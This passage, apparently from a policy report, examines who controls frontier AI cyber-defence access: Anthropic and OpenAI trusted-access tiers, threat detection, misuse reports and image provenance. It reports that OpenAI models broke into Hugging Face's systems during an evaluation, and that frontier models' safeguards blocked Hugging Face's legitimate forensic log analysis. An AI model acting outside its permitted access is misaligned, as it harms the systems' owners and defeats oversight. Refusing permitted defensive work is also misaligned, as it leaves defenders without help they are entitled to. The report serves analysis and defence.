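The firm also gave open-source organisations $4 million in cash, compared with the $100 million it offered in usage credits. That looks lopsided, because credits can't pay volunteer maintainers for their time. A later fund, described in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, provides $35 million to secure open-source projects, including patching, but again in credits.

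On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, among them power, water and healthcare companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access. By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That figure counts flaws found, and in open-source software far fewer have been fixed.

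Anthropic chose organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers broke it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools, at least a thousand times the 200 or so members.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI had begun two months earlier, on 5 February, with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and wanted a broader membership than Glasswing's. In April its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In a nine-page plan published the same month, OpenAI argued for opening advanced models, under tighter controls, to trusted defenders beyond a small approved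 group, according to TechInformed.

The firm also makes models specifically for security work. It began rolling out GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, as OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced. On 10 August it split membership into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, named after its Daybreak range of security products, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

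GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November, for a limited number of Red customers. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the model found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and produced working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. The owners had patched all of them. These were showcase results, so they are a poor guide to how often maintainers fix what AI finds, but they show that maintainers can fix a large batch of findings. OpenAI also trained the model on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, to teach it not to touch systems without permission.

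Anthropic adopted its own tiers in October, when it merged Glasswing into the larger Cyber Verification Program. The table shows what the two firms offered at the start of December 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | What members get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | organisations and individuals | help with incident response, malware analysis and checking flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | organisations, up to 75 users | exploit development and authorised attacks on systems, to test them |
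| Anthropic, Specialized Access | organisations, up to 25 users | authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | organisations and individuals | fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | organisations | fewer refusals from the strongest models, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

OpenAI's two tiers give very different access to GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest simulated network on every attempt. Blue members get the model with its ordinary safeguards, and only organisations with Red approval can use it with fewer refusals.

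Google has its own agent for finding vulnerabilities, Big Sleep. Google is also one of Glasswing's launch partners and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it is a developer, customer and distributor in this market.

### Choosing defenders

Policy researchers use the term differential access for shaping who can use an AI ability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. They describe three levels of restriction. A developer can *promote access* to a model that poses little risk, by publishing it or by paying defenders to adopt it. It can *manage access* to a riskier model with identity checks, tiers and monitoring. If a model would give a small criminal group the abilities of a state, the developer can *deny access by default* and admit only a few defenders, or run the model for them.

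To decide between these, the developer rates the model's skill in each kind of cyber work. AISI's scale, for example, runs from 0 for no skill to 6 for the skill of a well-resourced state. The model's overall rating is its highest score, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of work and 5 at another is rated 5.

The developer then rates defenders by maturity (how well they can secure and use the model) and criticality (how much harm would follow if attackers broke their systems). Makers of operating systems score high on both and should get access early. Power and water companies often have high criticality but low maturity, so they should get early access with training and support. Independent security researchers are a lower priority but worth admitting, because the flaws they find affect many other people.

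Every candidate should also meet a minimum standard, which includes reasonable security, no major regulatory violations and a record of resolving incidents. This undoes the priority given to many water companies, because the poor security that makes them need help is also a reason to turn them down.

Restricting a model too tightly can also harm defenders. Attackers may steal the model or get a similar one from a less careful developer. The defenders whom the first developer kept out would then face attackers who use it, without having had a chance to prepare.

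### A rural water utility

A hypothetical rural water utility has 4,000 customers, three plant operators and a technician who comes in once a week. Its pump controllers come from a large manufacturer, and the technician adjusts them from home through a remote-access program that nobody has updated for two years.

The utility is far too small to qualify for Glasswing, given the scale of harm Anthropic was looking for. The manufacturer might have qualified, and the utility would then benefit from its fixes once the technician installed them. But searching the manufacturer's code would not reveal the old remote-access program, which is the easiest way in.

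The utility could apply for Defense Access, the tier that Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) recommends for most operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The utility would need a paid plan and proof of its legal identity. It would also have to confirm that staff log in with a second proof of identity (two-factor login) and that every seven days it replaces the keys its programs use to reach the model. From 15 December 2026, the login method must also resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into revealing their credentials, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys. These rules are sensible, but fewer than half of British businesses had adopted any two-factor login. Even if the utility passes, someone still has to run the model and act on what it finds, which may have to wait until Thursday.

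OpenAI's offers suit the utility better. In September, it announced that it would approve every verified government entity for Daybreak Blue at half the commercial price. The utility should qualify if it belongs to an American town, but a private one would have to apply in the ordinary way. A similar utility abroad may not be able to get Daybreak at all, because it is not available in every region.

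The most promising offer provides human help as well as tools. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for essential services. One part is a pilot with MS-ISAC, an American body through which thousands of public organisations share warnings and help each other respond to attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* reports that the pilot combines Daybreak access with guided training and hands-on help for an initial group that includes water systems. If the utility got a place, it would have some of the labour it lacks, but most utilities will have to wait for the pilot to expand.

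The utility is more likely to get frontier AI through a product or service it buys from a security company. OpenAI's April plan included reaching small operators through such companies, and OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner programme that puts its models into other companies' products and services. Daybreak members outside that programme may not use their access for customers. Anthropic approves each outside service separately. In services staffed by people, the provider's employees run the model and the client sees only the finished work.

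This spares the utility the paperwork, but the utility relies on two companies and has a contract with only one. If the AI firm dropped the security company, the utility's scans could stop for reasons unrelated to the utility, and nobody would be obliged to tell it why.

### Who decides, and what they record

Both firms make the final decision on who gets access. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to improve others' security, and it warns that buying a contract does not guarantee access. Anthropic reviews applications for its top tier with the American government.

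In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also listed reasons why it might refuse an organisation. They include the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over its access, which depends on the laws of the country where it operates. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, though government teams can apply for Red Team Access. A foreign hospital could meet every other requirement and still be refused because of its country's laws.

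Anthropic keeps data from members' sessions by default to look for misuse, and its staff may review activity that its automated checks flag. Some customers are exempt. The firm is preparing a system that will let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. OpenAI does not automatically exempt members from data retention, so customers have to arrange an exemption separately.

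Firms have a good reason to keep records of how their models are used, since Anthropic caught GTG-1002 by noticing activity on its own service. But if a hospital uses a model to search its network for weaknesses, the firm's records may contain a fairly complete list of the ones the hospital has not fixed. That list would be valuable to an attacker, or to a government that demanded it.

Members have already objected to one change in how OpenAI uses such records. In late October the firm told them it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even where users had chosen not to share it. Some security specialists feared they would be training a competitor. Johnson reports that Matin then said members could still opt out of training, and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse. Members had no say in the rule, so they had to rely on OpenAI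 to correct its own notice.

### Losing access

Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's terms are broader: as of August 2026, its application form for organisations lets it suspend or end access without a refund whenever it judges this necessary for the security of its services or its business. An organisation that breaks the terms must also cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties, without the usual cap, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this.

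OpenAI withdrew researchers' access in August, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, an aggregator's summary of the news. Affected members described the loss on OpenAI's community forum, in the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*. Around 19 August, several found that Daybreak Blue had disappeared from their accounts without warning. One had used it for one day and another for more than a month.

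OpenAI replied in the thread that a technical issue had ended access for a limited number of users, who would have to verify themselves again. Several tried and failed. The member who had used Daybreak for more than a month wrote that support staff confirmed the issue and advised applying again. When the new application failed, the staff said they could neither restore the old approval nor change the new result. Another member failed three times, after which the system blocked further attempts.

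OpenAI gives a slightly different account of what appears to be the same episode on its help page. The firm says it corrected a fault in its verification process and then removed access from the affected accounts, and it apologises for the error. If so, OpenAI probably granted the original approvals by mistake and withdrew them on purpose once it found the fault. That would explain why so many people failed the second time.

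The forum posts can't show how many people lost access, since people with a problem are the most likely to post. But OpenAI's admission confirms that the removals happened. There is no sign that OpenAI wanted to punish anyone or extract a concession.

The episode showed that OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a verification decision or reveal which checks an applicant failed. In an earlier case, described in the thread *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a member who lost access in July because a paid plan had lapsed could not get it back either. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. Both firms handle complaints about their own decisions.

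Access can also end for routine reasons. If an organisation exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's developer platform, all its teams there lose their special access until it is back within the limit. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, about nine months after launching it. Members can move to a newer model if OpenAI approves them for one.

Former members keep the ordinary models, which can still review code and help repair known flaws, and they can apply to the other firm or download an open-weight model. They lose the extra help with tasks that the filters block. This is a nuisance for a hospital doing routine checks, but a week's wait for a new decision could be very damaging for one trying to analyse an intruder's malware overnight.

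### A temporary advantage

The firms argue that they have to be selective because defenders' lead is temporary. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, argues that models developed around the world can automate more and more of an attack, but can also help defenders find and fix weaknesses if defenders act now. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models in the same class as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

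The forecast has held up fairly well. In the autumn, the best open-weight models roughly matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. On that timetable, the partners who received Mythos Preview in April had until roughly October or November to prepare for attackers with similarly capable models. Organisations that joined in June had two months less, and those that waited for the wider programme in October had very little time left.

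Each new model gives its first users a fresh lead, so the advantage from any one model is temporary, but the firms can keep renewing it. Defenders who want to stay ahead need early access every time, which makes them dependent on the firms for longer than a single purchase would. Approval for one model does not always carry over to the next. OpenAI's Red members need separate permission for GPT-6 Cyber, and Anthropic moved Glasswing members to its top tier without a new review, but only for current models.

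The main criticism of selective access is that large, established companies gain most. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes it as a new centre of power in an industry where companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which all sell security products, had Mythos Preview from the start, while most of their smaller rivals did not. Anthropic also sells its own code-scanning product, Claude Security, and OpenAI sells a similar one as part of Daybreak, so both firms help decide which of their competitors get the best models.

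But starting with big companies makes sense for security, because a flaw fixed in Windows or Linux protects the hospital and the water utility as well as the company that found it. Access has also become easier to get since April. A small testing firm can now support an application for Red Team Access with one recent public credit for finding a flaw. Without a credit or accreditation, it can offer a year-old business registration, two certified testers and some evidence of its work. The criticism therefore applies more to the first six months than to December. But Anthropic still does not approve products that let customers put their own questions to the specially unlocked models, which makes it harder for a start-up to build a business on those models.

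In an open letter published on OpenAI's website in August, the industry asked governments to pay for cyber defence, beginning with essential services that lack staff or money. It also asked them to speed up the expansion of trusted access and to give hospitals, water utilities and local governments capable defensive tools. These measures would help the imaginary utility more than another round of flaw-finding at a large software company, but they would also send public money to the firms that sell the models. The letter proposes judging progress by how many organisations have protection, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work, which would be a useful safeguard against waste. By those measures, the 10,000 flaws Glasswing found would count for little until someone repaired them.

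Even approved members do not get the strongest models. Axios reported in November that AI firms hold stronger models than they sell. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September, it limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI placed in its highest category of cyber risk, "Critical". OpenAI had earlier paused some of its training for about two weeks because it could not rule out that another, unreleased model belonged in that category, SentiSense reports.

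When a frontier firm holds back a model, attackers can't use it either unless someone steals it, so a hospital without access isn't necessarily less safe. But the firm gets early knowledge of what attackers may be able to do in a few months. It can prepare its own systems first, and it decides how much of what it knows to share with everyone else.

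## Who detects attacks first?

Patching will not keep every intruder out, so the hospital also has to notice when someone has got in. Threat detection usually takes five steps:

1. Collect records. The hospital's computers, login system and network equipment log who signed in, which programs ran and where data went.
2. Spot a suspicious pattern. Software or an analyst notices that a payroll laptop is opening thousands of patient files at three in the morning.
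3. Attribute it. Investigators compare the intruder's tools and internet addresses with those of earlier attacks. This can take months, and the hospital can act without it.
4. Warn others. The hospital passes on signs that other organisations can look for, such as an address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file.
5. Block it. Staff disconnect the laptop and cancel stolen passwords, and anyone who received the warning blocks the address too.

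Compute helps mainly with spotting the pattern. Suppose the hospital's systems log a million events a day and an intruder causes ten of them. If a detector flags 90% of the intruder's events and 0.1% of the ordinary ones, staff get 9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. A better model that flags only 0.01% of ordinary events would cut the false alerts to about 100, which one analyst could check in a day.

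But no model can find a pattern in records that nobody kept. Who has the records depends on position, meaning ownership of the servers, models or networks that attackers pass through. If v is the share of intrusions that leave traces in a defender's records, and d is the chance that analysis picks up those traces, the chance of detection is

v × d

When v is one half, even perfect analysis misses half of all intrusions.

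### What victims notice

Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for clients, reports in *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) that victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of its 2025 cases, up from 43% a year earlier. An outside party told them in 34% of cases, and the attackers told them in the other 14%, often to demand a ransom. The figures cover only cases serious enough for someone to call in Mandiant, so they probably leave out many intrusions that victims caught early and dealt with alone.

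The median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, but the median for espionage was 122 days. Intrusions involving the stealthy program BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time such a victim starts looking, about ten months of records are gone, including those that would show how the intruder got in. Some intruders also hide in equipment at the edge of the network that cannot run ordinary detection software. Keeping logs for longer and collecting them from more machines would help these victims more than a stronger AI model.

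The best argument for using compute to detect attacks is speed. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand their access to a second group. Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, which is too short for any human analyst to read an alert.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested both advantages. The company's detection system used language models to sort security alerts, and several alerts together revealed the intrusion. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff then wanted AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in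 hours what would usually take days. Using their own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

Hugging Face had the records and a good enough model, so it did not need the best one. But it was slow to detect the attack. One of the attacking agents had been inside its systems for about two and a half days before the main attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). The company later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response. Hugging Face is also an AI company with its own hardware and specialists, and a hospital would have struggled to detect the attack as it did.

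OpenAI, whose models carried out the attack, had its own records. Its security team noticed the models' unusual activity and then contacted Hugging Face, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it still did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face could detect and stop the attack from its own records, but it needed OpenAI to attribute it. OpenAI also chose how much to reveal. It offered seven bullet points, while Hugging Face published a 23-page account in late July, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

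### What AI developers see

An AI developer can sometimes detect an attack before the victim has anything to record, because attackers use its service to prepare. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic, the researchers' employer, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts. About 69% had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, while only 6.5% had used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network.

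The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. This is weak evidence of how fast the threat is growing, because Anthropic designed the risk score and included only accounts with enough detail to classify. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes the most notable cases without giving a total. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude against Ukrainian and other European targets. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations in the group's plans and operations. Microsoft had separately reported in July on how the group delivered its malware, so two firms in different positions had each found part of the same campaign.

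The group's AI agents also tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it. Looking for the fingerprints of known files will be less useful against such attackers. Defenders will have to look for suspicious behaviour instead, which takes more analysis, so compute becomes more valuable to whoever has the records.

OpenAI counts operations rather than accounts. Its June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, described ten cases. Between February 2024 and October 2025, the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. Neither firm's figures measure how many attackers use AI, because each includes only what the firm found and chose to publish.

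Sometimes a developer needs a tip from a company that can see a different part of the attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says the company began investigating a Cambodian scam ring after a lead from WhatsApp. The scammers wrote their messages with ChatGPT but had to reach their victims through other companies' services.

Developers also lose track of users who switch to other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan an online smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user returned and asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which is the only reason OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead. The user's reports on similar operations mentioned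 Chinese open-weight models running on local machines.

This was propaganda, but hackers can also avoid a developer's monitoring by running a downloaded model on their own hardware. As open-weight models improve, the capable attackers who most want to hide will have less reason to use a closed service, and we will learn less about them from misuse reports. Even attackers who keep using closed services may hide behind someone else's account. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals used a victim's stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

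Two cases from Google show that owning a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting an AI-enabled attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a zero-day exploit that criminals planned to use on a large scale. Google's analysts concluded from the code's style, including an invented severity score, that an AI model had helped write it, but they did not think the model was Google's Gemini. They found the exploit through their research on criminal groups and worked with the software's maker to disrupt the plan. In the second case, the Slovak security company ESET was the first to identify PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sent requests to Gemini while it ran.

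### Clouds, networks and installed software

The largest cloud and software companies see a wider range of attacks than AI developers do, because they see attacks whether or not the attacker uses AI. Microsoft processes more than 165 trillion security signals a day and employs the equivalent of 35,000 full-time security engineers (Microsoft, 2026). According to the takeaways published with that report, combining records from devices, logins, email and networks can reveal attacks that would be invisible in any one of them. Cloudflare's network handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, so the company can recognise an attacker who tries many sites in turn, while each site's operator sees only one visit.

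These totals are a poor measure of protection. In October 2025, Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) put the number of signals at more than 100 trillion a day, up about 65% in a year. Over the same period, the number of new malicious files Microsoft blocked each day rose only from about 4.5 million (Strazdina, *Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2025*, 2025) to 4.7 million. Microsoft may have changed how it counts signals, and it stops many attacks without blocking a file, but blocked malware clearly did not grow in proportion to the data.

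In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) also described the volume of AI-directed attacks as low and noted that people still guide most complex intrusions. Sysdig, a much smaller security firm, named the first documented case of automated ransomware extortion.

### Microsoft in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how a company in such a position can become part of a state's defence. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote on 28 February 2022 that its analysts had detected a new wave of destructive cyberattacks on Ukraine several hours before the Russian invasion began. They warned the Ukrainian government about the malware, which erased the contents of computers, and named it FoxBlade. Within three hours Microsoft had updated its antivirus software to recognise it.

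ESET had announced the same malware on the evening of 23 February, calling it HermeticWiper, after finding it on hundreds of Ukrainian machines. ESET had a tiny fraction of Microsoft's computing power, but its antivirus software was popular in Ukraine. Both firms detected the attack because their products were already running on the computers it hit. Neither needed a frontier language model, and ChatGPT came out nine months later.

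Microsoft went on to supply much more than warnings. In April 2022 it reported that at least six groups aligned with the Russian state had carried out more than 237 operations against Ukraine, and it kept a secure line open to Ukrainian officials. It also helped the government move its data abroad. Ukrainian law had barred government bodies from keeping data in public clouds until parliament changed it a week before the invasion. Ministries then moved important records and services to data centres elsewhere in Europe, where they were safer from attacks like the Russian missile strike that hit a government data centre early in the war. In November 2022 Microsoft extended its free help through 2023 and valued its total support at more than $400 million.

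Ukraine came to depend on foreign companies both for early warning of attacks and for safe places to run government systems and store records. Storage is probably harder to replace, because another security firm could send warnings the next day, but moving a ministry's records takes weeks or months. Amazon and Google provided cloud services as well as Microsoft, so no single company could have withdrawn all of them. Most public information about Microsoft's role comes from Microsoft, which had good commercial reasons to publicise it. A firm that monitors a state's networks also learns a great deal about the state, which can give the firm leverage over it.

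Microsoft couldn't see everything, either. On the morning of the invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe, including some that the Ukrainian military used. Microsoft's view of Ukrainian computers was of little help in detecting this attack because it went through the network of Viasat, an American satellite company.

### Governments and sharing bodies

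Governments can get information about attackers that companies can't buy. Their spies may read an attacker's messages or have access to the attacker's computers, and so learn of an operation before it reaches a victim. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, argue that AI developers design their trusted-access programmes without a full view of the threats, while the American government has classified intelligence and knows which systems essential services rely on. One programme they mention, CRISP, lets American energy companies have their network data checked against such intelligence. Secrecy limits what governments can share, because a detailed warning can reveal how a spy agency got its information.

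Several kinds of organisation try to combine these partial views. National agencies such as Britain's NCSC warn victims and publish advice. Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) coordinate responses to attacks within a country. Sector exchanges let hospitals, banks or power companies warn each other about attacks on their industry.

Sharing information about attacks can work very well when a few parties trust each other. In April 2022, Ukraine's computer emergency response team worked with ESET and Microsoft to stop an attempt to cut the power with malware built for electrical substations. In the United States, the federal cyber agency CISA sent more than 1,200 warnings in 2023 to organisations that ransomware gangs appeared to have broken into but not yet locked out of their files. It relied heavily on tips from researchers and companies.

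Automatic sharing among many members has a worse record. CISA runs a free service that passes signs of attack between computers. In 2024, the inspector general of its parent department found that the number of signs shared had fallen by 93% in two years, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing. Members are tempted to free-ride on such a service, just as users of shared code are. Funding is another weakness. MS-ISAC, the exchange in OpenAI's pilot, lost its federal funding in September 2025 and began charging for membership, which is hardest on the small members who most need its warnings.

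Position matters even more for detecting biological threats, and frontier AI firms are less well placed to detect them. Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus may have to order DNA, and the company that makes it can compare the order with the sequences of known pathogens. If an outbreak begins, hospital laboratories get the first samples, and health agencies can connect cases in different cities or find traces of the virus in sewage. An AI firm may notice a suspicious question earlier than any of them, and biological misuse is one of the seven areas in Anthropic's September report. But the firm cannot tell from a conversation whether anyone has bought DNA or fallen ill. More compute would help a DNA company recognise a disguised sequence if the company checks its orders. Some companies do not, and a buyer refused by one company can try another unless the two share their refusals.

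## Who can vouch that content is authentic?

An attacker who cannot get into the hospital's network may still be able to imitate its director. An AI model can copy the director's voice from a short recording, and the attacker can then phone the finance office and ask it to pay a false invoice. Staff can stop this without AI by calling the director back on a number they know. But nobody can call the thousands of strangers who have seen a fake video of the hospital turning patients away, or heard an official dismiss a real photograph of a bombed ward as fake.

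Three kinds of tool could help those viewers. A camera or editing program can attach content provenance, a verifiable record of where a picture came from and how it changed. An AI generator can hide a watermark in everything it makes. If a picture has neither, a detector can estimate from the picture itself whether AI produced it. If any of these tools needed a frontier model or a great deal of compute, frontier AI holders would have another service they could withhold.

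### One photograph, from camera to reader

Content Credentials is the main standard for provenance. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains it, and its members include Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to the Wikipedia article *Content Credentials*.

The blog post *C2PA Investigations* (2025) gives the example of a photograph that the programmer Rob Pike took with a Leica M11-P. When this kind of camera takes a picture, it computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the file. It adds details such as the camera model and the date, then signs the record with a secret key stored in the camera. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the secret key can produce it.

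The blogger later cropped and brightened the picture in Adobe Lightroom. The edited file no longer matched Leica's hash, so Lightroom signed a second record, which covered the new version and kept the camera's record inside it. A reader who drops the file into a checking tool can see both records. The tool recomputes the hash, compares it with the signed one and checks the signatures. C2PA explains that the hashes won't match if someone has changed the picture since the last signature, even by accident.

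The camera recorded the wrong date because Pike had not set the clock. The signature proved only that the camera had recorded that date, not that the date was right. Similarly, a camera pointed at a fake picture on a good screen will sign the photo it takes.

A camera's small processor can sign a photo, and a reader's laptop can check the signature, in moments, so frontier compute gives no advantage in either task.

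### Who chooses the trusted signers

A forger can create a key and call it Leica's. The checking tool therefore looks for a certificate, in which a certificate authority states that the key belongs to an approved product. The tool accepts the certificate if it traces back to an authority on the C2PA trust list. Web browsers check websites in a similar way.

C2PA sets the rules for products and authorities and publishes the lists of both, according to slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025). It wrote a trust list into its standard in January 2024, but C2PA (2025) acknowledges that the list remained internal and unofficial until the coalition set up a programme to approve products. At first, companies simply declared that they met the requirements, because full audits would have delayed the launch, according to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025).

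C2PA can cut off signers by removing their certificate authority from its trust list, and an authority can cut off one company by revoking its certificates. According to *Content Credentials*, Nikon revoked its own certificates in 2025 because a flaw in the Z6 III camera's software let someone combine a fake image with a real one and still get a valid signature.

A signed picture can remain valid after its certificate expires or is revoked, because a separate time-stamping service can confirm that it was signed while the certificate was good, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*. A hostile supplier would therefore find it hard to discredit a ministry's past announcements, but it could stop readers' tools from recognising new ones.

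The ministry could work around this, because the standard is open and anyone who makes a checking tool can choose its list. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, has its own list. The ministry could publish its key and ask newspapers to accept it. But most readers will probably rely on the list that comes with their phone or social network, so the ministry would still lose many of them.

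### How many pictures carry a record

Leica and Nikon began adding Content Credentials to cameras in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025). Phones matter more, because people take most photographs with them. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones attached Content Credentials only to pictures edited with AI. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released later in 2025, sign every photograph taken with the built-in camera app.

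Few pictures on the web carry a signed record of their origin, so the lack of one is no evidence that a picture is fake. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) collected by July 2026 had such a record. Four of the 15 were on the IPTC's own website and the rest were on news sites. OpenAI had signed six of them, which means they came from its image generators. No camera maker was the latest signer of any of the 15, though the three that Adobe signed may contain an earlier record from a camera.

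Social networks can also lose the record or fail to show it. The investigative publication Indicator tested this by posting AI-made images and videos, which usually carry some machine-readable sign of their origin. It found that five large platforms correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts in October 2025. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a repeat of the test in March 2026 with more than 200 new images and videos. The table combines those results with an explanation from IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026).

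| Platform | AI items labelled, March 2026 | Known reason for misses |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | reads C2PA records but not the simpler tag that Meta uses |
| Pinterest | 67% | reads both, but not the version of C2PA that Google uses |
| YouTube | about 50% | does not read Meta's tag |
| TikTok | about a third | does not read Meta's tag |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | reads the simpler tag but not C2PA records |

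Meta owns Instagram and sits on C2PA's steering committee, yet its own generator did not appear to attach Content Credentials. Lack of compute clearly does not explain the failures, since these companies have plenty and LinkedIn and Pinterest did much better than Instagram in Indicator's audits. Those audits tested only AI-made items, so they are indirect evidence about camera photographs. But a platform that ignores C2PA records on AI images is unlikely to show them on camera photographs.

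### Watermarks

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that metadata can disappear when someone uploads a picture, resizes it or takes a screenshot. Even a careful platform cannot show metadata that is already gone. A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture.

Google's watermark, SynthID, uses two neural networks. After a generator has made a picture x, an encoder f changes it slightly to produce f(x). A decoder g later examines a picture and decides whether the mark is present. The developers train the two networks together to make as few mistakes as possible, while keeping

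d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

where d measures how different the two pictures look and ε is the largest difference the developers accept. During training they also crop, compress and recolour pictures at random, so that the decoder learns to find the mark after ordinary edits. The mark can carry a hidden message too, for instance to distinguish one generator from another.

In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of edit to test the version of the watermark that Google offers its partners. The decoder, set to raise false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked pictures, found 99.98% of the watermarks, and 98.06% after the most severe combinations of edits. The best rival, a model that anyone can download from Meta, found 90.62% across the ordinary edits. Gowal and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, so they were testing their employer's product.

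Other watermarks are more fragile. Reuters generated 40 pictures with Meta's Muse Image and ran them through Meta's detector, which recognised them all. After Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size, the detector missed 55%, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes*. Meta replied that the detector was still a preview.

These tests involved ordinary edits, and someone who wants to remove a mark will try harder. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks require substantial resources. They also worry about forgery. If an official could add Google's mark to a genuine photograph of the bombed ward, many people would conclude that AI had made it. One remedy is to store a numerical fingerprint of every generated picture and accept a mark only if the picture matches a stored fingerprint. Only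 the generator's owner can do this on a large scale.

Watermarking takes little compute compared with generation, and Google aims for it to add only a single-digit percentage to the time it takes to make an image. Whoever holds the decoder controls who can check for the mark. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* announced that the public could check pictures for its mark through Gemini, by which time the company had marked more than 20 billion items. If Google closed that service, the marks would remain in the pictures, but most people would have no way to read them.

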